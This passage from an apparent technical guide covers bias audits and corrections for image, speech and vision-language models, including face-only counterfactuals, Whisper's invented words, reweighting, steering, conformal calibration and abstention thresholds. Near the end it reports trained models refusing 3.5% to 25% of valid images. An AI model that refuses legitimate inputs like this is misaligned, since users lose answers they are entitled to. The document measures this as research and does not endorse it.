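bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers, and r is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 questions out of 100, follows the stereotype on 30 and goes against it on 10. Then r is 0.75 and the score is 100 × (1 − 0.6) × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 20. A model that never answers "unknown" but splits its guesses evenly scores zero, although all 100 of its answers are unsupported. The counts of each type of answer are therefore more useful than the score alone.

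All the questions in the picture version are ambiguous, so a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score. An auditor should mix in questions that the picture does answer, as BBQ does in text. Models also identified people's religion from the pictures correctly 84.8% of the time, probably from clothing or headwear. This is fair when testing whether a visible sign of religion triggers a stereotype, but it means that the pictures gave some information about religion itself.

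### Changing only the face

Photographs of different people also differ in clothing, setting and light, any of which could affect a model's judgment. To isolate the face, an auditor can:

1. Edit only the face in each real photograph, making one version for every group.
2. Have people check that the clothes, pose, expression and apparent age have stayed the same.
3. Ask for the same judgment about every version. When comparing two pictures, show them in both orders.
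4. Include several different faces from the same group. If these change the judgment as much as faces from other groups do, the editing or ordinary variation between faces could explain the result.

In January 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues published a test of this kind in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and made ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

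When models had to choose between two versions, they tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the person the user would feel safer approaching. In the income comparisons, Black women often lost to most other groups and white men often won. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79% of the pairings between groups were almost completely one-sided on income, compared with 3% on safety.

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap, much as choosing the most probable reconstruction amplifies a majority. The researchers also discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mainly because the model refused to choose. But refusing is a sound response when asked to infer income from a face, because the face doesn't provide enough information, so an auditor should report refusals as a finding.

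In another task, the models saw a portrait with a short biography and recommended a salary. Each portrait appeared with the same 50 biographies for its occupation, which made 24,000 combinations. Changing only the face changed the recommendations. Race gaps were widest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who weren't white, but in other occupations the gaps could shrink or reverse. Gender gaps were usually smaller. Because the gaps vary by occupation, an operator has to test the specific decision the system will support.

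The choice of reference population also matters here. Real pay gaps might justify different estimates of what two people currently earn, but they do not justify recommending different salaries for people with identical biographies.

An automated check found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the edited pictures, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may have changed a person's expression or apparent age. The main patterns held when they checked for such flaws, but the results come from 48 photographs and do not estimate how often bias occurs in everyday use.

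### Words that nobody spoke

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues examined the text that it adds to transcripts. According to the summary in *Calm-Whisper* (2025), about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. Of these additions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Whisper added text disproportionately often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, especially when recordings contained long stretches without speech.

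Pauses may account for some of the difference between speakers with and without aphasia. An auditor can test this by comparing recordings that contain equal amounts of silence, or by adding silence to recordings of speakers without aphasia. If a difference remains when the amounts of silence match, something else about the speech or the model must contribute.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024), an early attempt to fix the problem, ran a modified Whisper on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had analysed. The modified model produced no harmful inventions, but it repeated phrases in a loop on 10 recordings. The developers removed these repetitions by deleting words that lasted less than 50 milliseconds.

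The equivalent of a blank image is a recording with no speech. The correct transcript is empty, so any text is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on different kinds and lengths of sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. Common inventions included repeated acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles, which probably reflect the transcripts in Whisper's training data.

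Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a much higher rate, 86.88%, for the same model. They reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting signals inside the model, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The gap between the two starting rates suggests that the result depends heavily on the sounds and settings. An operator should test with the noises its own microphones pick up, such as ventilation, typing or hold music.

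These results all concern Whisper and its variants, so they do not show how often other speech systems invent words. The same test works on those systems, and an auditor can add a spoken version of the broken-pattern test. Several people read familiar sentences with one word changed, such as "the early bird catches the bus", and the auditor counts how often the transcript has "worm" instead.

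## Changing what gets filled in

Once an audit has found a skew, the ways to correct it depend on what the operator has access to. An operator who runs the sampling code can change how it picks a completion. One who has group labels can also change the prior, and one with access to training can change the model itself. Operators can also give a finished model extra evidence, and they can steer some models during generation.

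### Sampling instead of searching

An operator can replace a search like PULSE's with posterior sampling and keep the same trained model. Jalal and colleagues did this with Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeats one small update:

new x = x + γ ∇ log p(x | y) + √(2γ) ξ

Here x is the current picture, y is the input and γ is the step size. The gradient, ∇ log p(x | y), is the direction in which the picture becomes more probable given the input. The last term adds fresh noise, with ξ drawn separately for each pixel from a standard bell curve.

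Without the noise, the picture would move to a nearby peak of the posterior and stop there, much like a most-probable reconstruction. The noise keeps moving it away from the peak, so over a long enough run with small enough steps, each kind of candidate appears in proportion to its posterior probability.

The amount of noise therefore matters. In theory, halving it has the same effect as raising the posterior to the fourth power. If two kinds of picture have equally wide peaks and odds of 3:1, the odds become 81:1. An operator who turns the noise down to get cleaner pictures would bring back majority amplification. (Ordinary diffusion samplers use noise differently, and in the digit models that Roos and colleagues tested, adding it strengthened the bias.)

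For enlarging a photograph, the gradient splits into a part from the prior and a part from the evidence:

new x = x + γ [ s(x; σ) − Aᵀ(Ax − y) / σ² ] + √(2γ) ξ

The trained network supplies s(x; σ), the direction in which to change the current picture x to make it more probable under the training data at noise level σ. A shrinks x, so Ax − y is the difference between the shrunken picture and the input y, and Aᵀ spreads that difference back over the pixels it came from. If four pixels average 110 and the input pixel is 100, this correction lowers all four equally. It changes an even patch and a striped patch with the same average by the same amount, so the choice between them depends on the prior and the noise.

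For faces, Jalal and colleagues ran 6,933 updates while lowering the noise level σ from 348 to 0.01. The high initial noise lets the picture move between very different candidates, and the details settle as the noise falls. With StyleGAN2, they updated the generator's random inputs instead of the pixels, which took 1,500 updates, compared with 100 for PULSE. They had to choose a different final noise level for the smallest inputs.

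One of their tests used 60 cat and 140 dog pictures made by the generator itself, so the prior was correct by construction. From 8×8 inputs, PULSE got 48 cats and 4 dogs wrong, while Langevin sampling got 11 cats and 14 dogs wrong. But from 2×2 inputs, Langevin sampling got 45 cats and 24 dogs wrong, which is more lopsided than chance would usually produce. The researchers point out that one such result is unsurprising among so many tests, but an operator should still check that errors are symmetric at every input size in use.

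### Why diffusion methods only approximate the posterior

At each denoising step, a diffusion-based restorer needs to know how probable the input is given a picture that is still partly noise. Burns and Fridovich-Keil explain that this means averaging over every clean picture, x₀, that the noisy picture, xₜ, might become:

p(y | xₜ) = ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | xₜ) dx₀

Estimating this average directly would take far too long, because it would mean running the rest of the denoising many times at every step. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) instead uses a single picture, the average of all the clean pictures.

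Suppose a pixel in the noisy picture is equally likely to end up at 80 or 200, and the input is a measurement of that pixel with a typical error of 10. If the input is 200, one of the two outcomes matches it exactly. But DPS compares the input with their average, 140, and treats the match as about 65 million times less probable than a perfect one. If the input is 140, DPS finds a perfect match, although both outcomes are 60 away from it.

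Other methods also use the spread of the possible clean pictures, but they still replace a complicated set of candidates with one bell curve. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) tested three common methods on four tasks, using artificial signals whose exact posterior the researchers could sample. None was calibrated, meaning the frequencies in their samples did not match the true probabilities.

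Operators can tune these methods by adjusting the guidance weights. *Getting Your Guidance Weights Right in diffusion and flow-matching posterior sampling* (2026) proposes choosing the weights by simulation. The method runs the sampler, sets the weights for one step to reduce the error, then fixes them and moves on to the next step, so each choice accounts for errors introduced by earlier steps. The best weights depend on the sampler, so an operator who changes the sampler has to repeat the tuning.

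An upgrade that produces better pictures can make sampling worse. Xu and colleagues concluded that DPS behaves like a search for the most probable reconstruction, then improved its picture quality by strengthening that search. Their version takes several steps towards the input at each stage and returns to the surface of a sphere, a technique they took from PULSE. This may suit someone who wants one sharp picture, but an operator who wants the groups in the right proportions should repeat the audit before adopting it.

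### Reweighting the groups

Exact sampling from a model trained on the wrong population still gives the wrong proportions. An operator who can label the groups can correct this by multiplying each group's posterior probability by the ratio of its target share to its share in the model's prior, then rescaling the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the model's prior is 80% A and 20% B, and the operator wants equal shares. The correction for a blurred picture with a posterior of 67% A and 33% B is as follows.

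| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with the 80/20 prior | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Multiplier | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Corrected posterior | 33% | 67% |

This works because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the multiplier replaces the old prior with the new one. The denominator should be the group's share of the model's output when it generates without any input, since a generator doesn't always reproduce the group shares in its training data.

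An operator can apply the correction without retraining by discarding some completions. In this example, the program keeps every completion that shows B and a random quarter of those that show A, because 0.625 is a quarter of 2.5. Of 300 completions, 200 show A and 100 show B, so about 50 and 100 remain. The program generates two completions, on average, for each one it keeps. Jalal and colleagues instead propose training a GAN on the reweighted population and sampling from the GAN.

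Their theorem on equal representation rates also relies on reweighting. The program samples as though the population were

p(x) = Σ λᵢ p(x | x belongs to group i)

where λᵢ is the weight of group i and the weights add up to one. With more than two groups, the right weights may be unequal.

Suppose a quarter of A's photographs are clear, while the rest of A's and all of B's and C's look alike. With equal weights, the program represents 45% of A correctly and 36% each of B and C. Weights of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% bring all three rates to 40%.

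According to the theorem, such weights exist for any list of groups that don't overlap, but a small change to this example shows that the theorem needs a further condition. If three quarters of A's photographs clearly show the group, at least 75% of A will be represented correctly whatever the weights, because weights have no effect on clear photographs. B and C still have to share the ambiguous photographs, so their rates cannot both exceed 50%. An operator should therefore calculate the rates that a set of weights produces rather than assume that some set will equalise them.

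Reweighting also fails when a group barely appears in the model's output. Suppose B's share is 0.1%. A batch of 1,000 completions contains one B face on average, and more than a third of batches contain none. Reweighting can't add a B face to a batch that has none, and giving a single face a weight of 500 only makes the program return it repeatedly. The formula assumes that the model can already generate the full variety of faces in each group, which a model trained on only ten faces from a group can't do.

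Labelling errors make this worse. If the attribute classifier mislabels 1% of A faces as B, the same batch contains about ten mislabelled A faces and one real B face. The correction would then mostly promote the mislabelled A faces.

### Changing the training

An operator who can train the model can teach it to represent a rare group better. *Debiasing Image-to-Image Translation Models*, by Tanjim, Singh and colleagues (2022), introduced the method that later studies call fair-pSp. They noticed that the original pSp removed glasses even when they were clearly visible in the small photograph, and only about 5% of the training faces wore glasses.

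The face generator inside pSp could draw glasses perfectly well. The fault was in the encoder, the network that turns the small photograph into the generator's inputs, because it gave rare faces almost the same numbers as common ones. The researchers left the generator alone and changed the encoder's training in three ways:

1. Balanced sampling. Each batch of training pictures contains as many faces with glasses as without. The rare pictures have to repeat, so the program shifts, flips or rescales them to add some variety.
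2. Contrastive learning. An added penalty pulls the encoder's numbers for faces with glasses towards each other and pushes them away from those for faces without.
3. A classifier penalty. A separate classifier looks at each finished face. If the original wears glasses and the classifier gives them a probability of 10%, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. At 90% it is only 0.1.

To contrast the pictures, the second step measures the similarity zᵢ·zₚ between the encoder's numbers for picture i and for another picture p of the same kind. The penalty for that pair is

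−log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zₓ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over every other picture x in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the penalty distinguishes close pictures from distant ones. It is small when i resembles p much more than it resembles the rest.

A different classifier scored each enlarged face out of 100 for the rare trait it should have, and the table gives the average scores.

| Trait | Original training | Balanced sampling only | All three changes |
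|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 15.3 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| Baldness | 63.9 | 88.9 | 91.6 |
| Hat | 23.2 | 60.7 | 80.8 |

Balanced sampling produced most of the improvement for glasses and baldness. Improving the score for hats also required the classifier penalty, which raised it to 78.3 even without contrastive learning. Scores for people without these traits stayed near 98, and the visible difference from the originals hardly changed.

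In another test, the researchers trained a different network on 4,950 shoes and 50 bags to turn outlines into photographs. The original network tended to fill the gap between a bag and its strap, because the outlines of shoes are always filled. Balanced sampling alone did not stop this, but all three changes together reduced it.

The method requires the operator to know which trait is at risk, and it corrects one trait at a time. In an example from Tanjim and colleagues, the model still left out a bald man's glasses after training for baldness, and gave him hair after training for glasses. Treating each combination of traits as its own group would solve this for two traits, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with few or no images.

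These tests mainly concerned traits visible in the small photograph, so the training fixed a network that wasn't using the available evidence. Training cannot supply an answer that the photograph doesn't contain. In the tests by Laszkiewicz and colleagues, fair-pSp still changed many people's apparent race after balanced training. Each time it is given the same ambiguous input, it produces a face from the same group.

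### Adding a photograph of the same person

Unlike the controls described so far, another photograph of the person in the picture can give the program new information about that person. *FaceMe* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion-based restorer that accepts one or more clear photographs of the person alongside the damaged one. The result must be realistic and consistent with the input, as usual, but it must also show the same person.

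A face-recognition network and a general image encoder extract features from each reference photograph. The program starts with the fixed prompt "a photo of face" and replaces the numbers for the word "face" with these features. Another network, called a ControlNet, guides the result towards the damaged photograph.

Training the two parts together made the ControlNet follow the damaged photograph less and less closely. The researchers therefore kept only the part that extracts identity from this joint training, froze it, and trained a new ControlNet with it. In this second stage they withheld the identity features half the time so that the ControlNet also learned to rely on the damaged photograph.

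Restoring a face takes seconds and needs no retraining for each new person. The reference photographs can differ from the damaged one in pose, expression and lighting. Earlier diffusion methods typically needed 5 to 20 photographs and separate training for each person.

A reference photograph is evidence, so it narrows the posterior, whereas changing the prior only changes which guess is favoured. In the reweighting example, the correction turned 67% A and 33% B into 33% A and 67% B, which left the program as uncertain as before. Suppose the operator keeps the 80/20 prior and adds a reference photograph that is 100 times as probable if the person belongs to B. The odds of A fall from 2:1 to 1:50, a probability of about 2%. With a 50/50 prior, the probability would be 0.5%, so the choice of population hardly matters once the photograph is added.

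This holds only if the reference shows the right person. Given a photograph of someone else, the program could produce a convincing image of that other person that still passes the consistency check, because a badly blurred input fits many people. Even the right photograph leaves some details open, such as whether the person was smiling or wearing glasses in the blurred image.

The features may also be less reliable for some groups. Liu and colleagues made their training references by generating new poses of portraits from FFHQ, a mostly white collection of Flickr photos. They used an automatic similarity score to reject generated images that no longer looked like the same person. An operator should compare identity errors between groups before relying on the result. A written description of the person's appearance can also serve as evidence, though it is less specific.

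### Steering a text-to-image model

A prompt such as "a CEO" does not refer to a particular person about whom more evidence could be provided, so an operator who wants a different mix has to change the model's default. *DebiasPI* (2025) does this by revising the prompt over a series of pictures until their attributes, as labeled by a classifier, match a target. The method cannot produce a skin tone the model is unable to generate, and it will revise the prompt wrongly if the classifier mislabels the pictures.

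Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, leave the prompt alone and change the numbers that the text encoder makes from it. Their method, Text Embedding Steering, works as follows:

1. Make a quick preview from each random start, and rank the previews by how male or female they look to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text.
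2. Assign half the pictures to each gender, following the ranking so that each needs as little change as possible.
3. Make a small early change to the prompt's numbers. Then, between about 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, repeatedly estimate the finished picture.
4. Adjust the numbers so that the estimate looks more like its assigned gender while still matching the original prompt. A penalty discourages large changes.

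The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with six professions, making 600 pictures in each of five runs. Their imbalance score, where lower is better, fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. The repeated adjustments were essential, since in a separate comparison the early change alone lowered the gender score only from 0.82 to 0.81.

The main drawback is that each picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2. The program also needed almost three times as much memory. The pictures changed in other ways too, and their similarity to the uncorrected versions averaged 76 out of 100 after gender steering and 70 after race steering.

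The effect on picture quality is harder to judge. Gender steering improved the standard realism score from 259 to 226, but that score compares the output with photographs from FairFace, a racially balanced collection. A more varied set of people could therefore improve the score without making any single picture more realistic. With a slightly different prompt, the score worsened from 275 to 304. But the paper lists the same scores for the uncorrected model in this test as for an older version of Stable Diffusion in another, so it is uncertain how much the score worsened.

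### Steering each person in a scene

When a picture has several people, a single correction pushes all of them in the same direction. A batch can then look balanced overall even though each picture shows people from only one group. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) steer each person separately in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*.

Their program lets the model work normally for the first few steps. It then uses the model's internal attention patterns, which record how strongly parts of the picture relate to each other, to mark the area that each person occupies. Each person receives a random combination of one of four races and one of two genders. For the next six steps, the program calculates one normal adjustment and one steered adjustment per person, and combines them:

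final = normal + λ Σ (steeredᵢ − normal) × maskᵢ

The mask is 1 inside person i's area and 0 elsewhere, so the steering leaves the background and the other people largely unchanged. The parameter λ sets the steering strength.

The researchers generated 4,500 pictures with each method, using 30 occupations and two to four people per picture. The table gives results for FLUX.1-Dev. Variety within a picture runs from 0, when everyone belongs to the same group, to 1. For the other two scores, 0 means equal shares across all the pictures.

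| Method | Variety within a picture | Race imbalance | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Same steering for everyone | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Separate steering for each person | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Steering everyone the same way gave the best overall balance but the least variety within each picture. Steering each person separately increased that variety but barely improved the gender balance. The gender score of 0.50 means that one gender still made up 75% of the faces, compared with 80% without steering. The race score of 0.30 could mean that one group made up 47% of the faces or that another made up less than 3%, so an operator needs to see each group's share.

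The highest possible variety is not necessarily the right goal either. Two people picked at random from eight equally common groups belong to the same group one time in eight, so such pairs score 0.875 on average.

In a study, 65 raters judged the pictures made with separate steering more diverse in 88% to 91% of comparisons. They were about evenly split on which picture matched the prompt better, except that they strongly preferred separate steering to steering everyone the same way.

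With the extra calculations, each picture took 1.6 times as long to generate for two people and 2.2 times as long for four. The program finds people less accurately when four or more overlap. It also ignores what the prompt specifies, so a request for "four male doctors" still produces a mix of genders. Google's Gemini app had a similar fault in 2024. For now, an operator has to switch off the steering for such prompts because the program can't recognise them.

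### Choosing a control

| Control | Access needed | Information needed | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | The sampling code and the trained model | How the input was degraded | Keeps the model's prior, gives the smaller of two groups a higher error rate, and is only approximate in most diffusion methods |
| Reweighting | Repeated completions, or retraining | Group labels, the model's own shares and a target | Cannot restore a group the model hardly ever produces, and depends on the list of groups |
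| Balanced sampling, contrastive learning and a classifier penalty | Training | Labels for each trait at risk | Misses traits nobody listed, and still guesses when the input is ambiguous |
| Reference photographs | A restorer built to accept them | One or more photographs known to show the same person | Produces a convincing error if the person is wrong, and leaves temporary details open |
| Text embedding steering | The model's internal calculations, but no retraining | A target and a model that recognises the attribute | Takes almost 12 times as long, and changes other parts of the picture |
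| Separate steering for each person | The model's internal calculations, and a trained person detector | A target for the people in each scene | Overrides explicit requests, works less well in crowds, and leaves much of the gender skew |

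## Showing alternatives or declining to complete

Suppose a museum uses a generative model to restore an old portrait that has lost the area around the sitter's eyes, and no record shows whether the man wore glasses. Changing the sampler or the weights would change how often the model adds glasses, but viewers would still have no sign that the restored area was a guess. The museum can instead show several versions, mark the doubtful area, leave it unrestored, or label the result as partly generated.

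### More realism, more uncertainty

These measures are more necessary when pictures are sharper, because a sharper picture can be less accurate. In the earlier example of a pixel whose true brightness was either 200 or 80, posterior sampling had twice the average squared error of always returning the mean.

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for uncertainty. If a program's outputs are perfectly realistic, its error has at least twice the uncertainty that the input itself leaves. Uncertainty here is measured by entropy power, which for the program's error is the variance of an equally unpredictable bell curve.

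Their strict definition of perfect realism requires the completions of every input to vary exactly as the possible originals do, which only posterior sampling achieves. A program that returns the same sharp face every time does not meet this definition, but a user who sees only that face can't tell how many others were possible.

### Several completions

Running a sampler repeatedly is the simplest way to get alternatives, but a handful of random samples can easily miss a rare one. The chance that n independent samples all miss a possibility with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, ten samples miss it 60% of the time, and an operator needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

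Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023), in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, give an example from RePaint, a diffusion-based inpainting method. When they masked a person's eyes, none of ten completions included glasses, but 2 out of 100 did. They therefore tried choosing a small set of pictures for their differences:

1. Generate 100 completions.
2. Describe each one with numbers from a network trained to recognise features such as smiles, hair colour and glasses.
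3. Pick one completion at random. It will usually be of the commonest kind.
4. Add the completion that differs most from those already picked, and repeat until there are five.

Viewers judged these sets of five completions more varied than random sets. To check that the sets still covered the likely answers, the researchers generated one more completion and asked viewers whether any of the five looked very similar to it. They said yes about 60% of the time, roughly as often as for random sets.

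Generating 100 pictures to keep five is slow, so the researchers also built a faster method that generates five together and, during denoising, pushes each one away from its nearest neighbour. Viewers found these sets more varied than ordinary samples in 70% of comparisons for enlargement and 60% for inpainting. Pushing the pictures apart can make them match the input slightly less well, so an operator should check each one for consistency.

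A set chosen for variety no longer shows how probable each answer is. One of the five portraits may have glasses when only 2% of the samples did, so the museum should print that percentage beside the picture. The set also can't include anything missing from the original 100 samples, and an answer with a 1% probability will be missing 37% of the time. If the numbers produced by the network in step 2 don't reflect skin tone, the five faces may differ only in their smiles.

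A tree can show both the variety of alternatives and their probabilities. In *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees*, Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024) trained a network to return a small set of alternatives, each with a probability, in a single run. Their method groups similar alternatives into branches. A branch's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and its image is the average of their images, weighted by probability. If two alternatives have probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a pixel's brightness is 80 in the first and 110 in the second, their branch has a probability of 30% and shows that pixel at 90.

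A user who wants to know whether a hidden mouth could be open follows the open-mouth branch of the tree and ignores the rest. The tree performed about as well as grouping many samples from a diffusion model and was orders of magnitude faster. But its pictures are averages, so those near the top are blurry, and if the tree has few levels, a rare completion can be merged into a larger branch.

### Marking what is uncertain

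A program can attach a margin of error to one detail instead of showing whole alternatives. Conformal calibration sets that margin from the program's past errors. For example, the museum could use it to set a range meant to contain the true brightness of a sitter's cheek 80% of the time.

1. Collect nine portraits with known originals that the developers did not use to train the program.
2. Damage them in the same way as the real inputs, restore them, and record how far each restored cheek is from the true brightness. Suppose the errors, in order, are 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 20 and 45.
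3. Multiply the number of portraits plus one by the target, and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Take the eighth-smallest error, which is 20.
5. Restore the new portrait and go 20 either way. If its cheek comes out at 130, the range is 110 to 150.

This works because the new portrait's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked. In eight of those places, it is no larger than 20.

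The guarantee holds on average. If an operator repeated the whole procedure many times, each time drawing the calibration portraits and the new portrait from the same population, at least 80% of the ranges would contain the true value. This is true even if the restoration program is bad, but a bad program will produce ranges too wide to be useful.

*Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) applies the same idea to whole pictures to separate trusted areas from doubtful ones. The method generates several enlargements of a picture and marks as doubtful the places where they vary by more than a threshold. It sets the threshold on calibration pictures so that the worst error in the trusted area, averaged over pictures, stays below a chosen limit.

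In their examples, the area marked as doubtful was often large, though it did differ from the original. Comparing slightly blurred versions of the pictures made this area smaller, but small errors may then go unmarked. The calibration pictures also have to be new to the model. If 50 of 100 calibration pictures had been in its training data, the guaranteed limit on the average error would almost double.

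In *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) let the user decide how large an error counts as a failure and what share of failures the program may miss. On surgical video enlarged twofold, with a 10% limit on misses, the program missed 10.8% of the worst failures and marked 2.7% of the picture. With a 5% limit, it missed 5.3% and marked 4.0%.

For an attribute such as glasses, conformal calibration gives a set containing "glasses", "no glasses" or both. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that a program can reach 90% coverage on a yes-or-no question by returning both answers 90% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 10%, so that every single answer it gives is wrong. An operator who wants to act only on single answers has to measure their accuracy separately.

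### Coverage for groups and individuals

Average coverage can also hide a group for which the ranges often miss the true value. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a population that is 95% white and 5% Black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients still averages just over 90%.

*With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed calibrating each group separately as a partial remedy and called the result equalized coverage. In the museum example, portraits of women would get a margin based only on errors in other portraits of women.

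*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. High-risk groups had too little coverage in 57 of 68 checks, although average coverage was on target. The paper's summary attributes these shortfalls to ranges calibrated on everyone, but in the detailed results those ranges reach the target for many of the groups, so the 57 probably also include failures of group-wise calibration.

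Group-wise calibration fails when a group is small. With four calibration patients and a 95% target, step 3 requires the fifth-smallest error, but there are only four. Using the largest of them covers only four in five new patients, and reaching 95% takes at least 19 calibration patients. Among people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, group-wise ranges with a 95% target covered only 58%. Zhong and colleagues raised this to 93% by pooling data from repeated splits and never letting a group's range be narrower than the general one, but the resulting ranges were 1.6 times as wide as the general range. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also notes that methods aimed at finer groups often produce larger, less informative sets.

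In restoration, the operator has to know which group a person belongs to before choosing that group's margin, and a badly blurred photograph may not show this. Using the widest margin of any group is safe but less informative.

No method can extend the coverage guarantee to each individual without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that a method that did so would have to return ranges of infinite average length.

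Calibration doesn't remove the choice of reference population either. Suppose a range covers 95% of group A and 70% of group B. If the calibration set is 80% A, average coverage is 90%. In a city where 10% of people belong to A, the same range covers 72.5%. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend reweighting the calibration set when the mix in the new setting is known, and collecting new calibration data when the images themselves have changed. An operator who doesn't know the mix of people in the incoming portraits can't predict the coverage.

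### When to withhold an answer

Sometimes the uncertainty is too great for any answer to be worth giving. The costs of a wrong answer and a withheld one determine where to draw the line. Suppose a wrong detail costs the museum 20 minutes of correction, while a withheld detail costs a curator 3 minutes of examination. If p is the probability that the program's best answer is right, filling in the detail is cheaper on average when

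20 × (1 − p) < 3, or p > 85%

If the program's guess has a two-thirds probability of being right, filling in the area loses 6.7 minutes on average, so the program should leave it blank. At 90%, the average loss falls to 2 minutes and the program should fill it in. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

The same threshold can also be used to score a test. For a threshold of 85%, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 0.15 for a correct answer, deducts 0.85 for a wrong one, and gives zero for abstention. Answers that are right 90% of the time earn 0.05 on average, while those right 80% of the time lose 0.05.

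The probability p still depends on the prior. A threshold of 85% means odds of 5.7 to 1. If group A makes up 80% of the population, the odds start at 4 to 1 for A. The program then shows a member of A if the evidence in the picture favours A by at least 1.4 to 1, but shows a member of B only if it favours B by at least 23 to 1. In an evenly divided population, the evidence would have to favour either group by 5.7 to 1. A threshold can therefore leave a larger share of the smaller group's portraits unrestored, so an operator should report the share withheld for each group.

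### Whether models abstain when they should

A threshold is only useful if the program's confidence reflects the evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) sets two conditions. Raising the threshold should steadily reduce errors among the remaining answers, and confidence should fall when the input gets worse.

Vision-language models often fail the second condition. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models often kept the same answer as the researchers blurred a picture, even after the outlines of objects had become indistinguishable. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose as images degraded. For nearly every model, the average loss among other models was closer to its actual loss than its own prediction was.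 The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further off than that average, compared with 15 points for open models. Measuring a model's accuracy at several levels of blur is safer than relying on its own prediction.

For *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built 2,079 test questions and made about half of them unanswerable by hiding, damaging or contradicting the evidence. The table gives results for the science and engineering questions. "Strong warning" means the instructions spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer, and "second check" means another copy of the model reviewed each answer under the ordinary instructions.

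| Model and setting | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary instructions | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, strong warning | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5, second check | 53.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary instructions | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong warning | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second check | 38.2% | 82.9% |

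No system exceeded 65% on both kinds of question. The models tended to abstain when evidence was missing but tried to interpret evidence that was damaged or contradictory. A blurred photograph is closer to the second case. Both models date from 2025, so the test is more useful for its method than as evidence of how the newest models behave.

*OneScene-Bench* (2026), a newer test on open models, gave Gemma-4-31B questions without their images. The model declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 that involved counting. Three other models declined none. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that abstains on one kind of question will abstain on another.

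*Dr. No* (2026) describes "dual accuracy", a single score that gives credit only when a model correctly answers a solvable question and declines its unsolvable counterpart. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

Stating the threshold in the prompt is unreliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%, and another in which an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. Both experiments used text questions. An operator can avoid the problem by measuring the model's confidence and applying the threshold in separate software.

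Training models to decline works better than instructing them to, but trained models also refuse some valid images. When Ahmed and colleagues trained their ten open models to decline black or wrong images, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved images that were wrong but of the expected kind. Across four training runs of one model, the share of valid images refused varied from 3.5% to 25%, so each trained version needs its own test.

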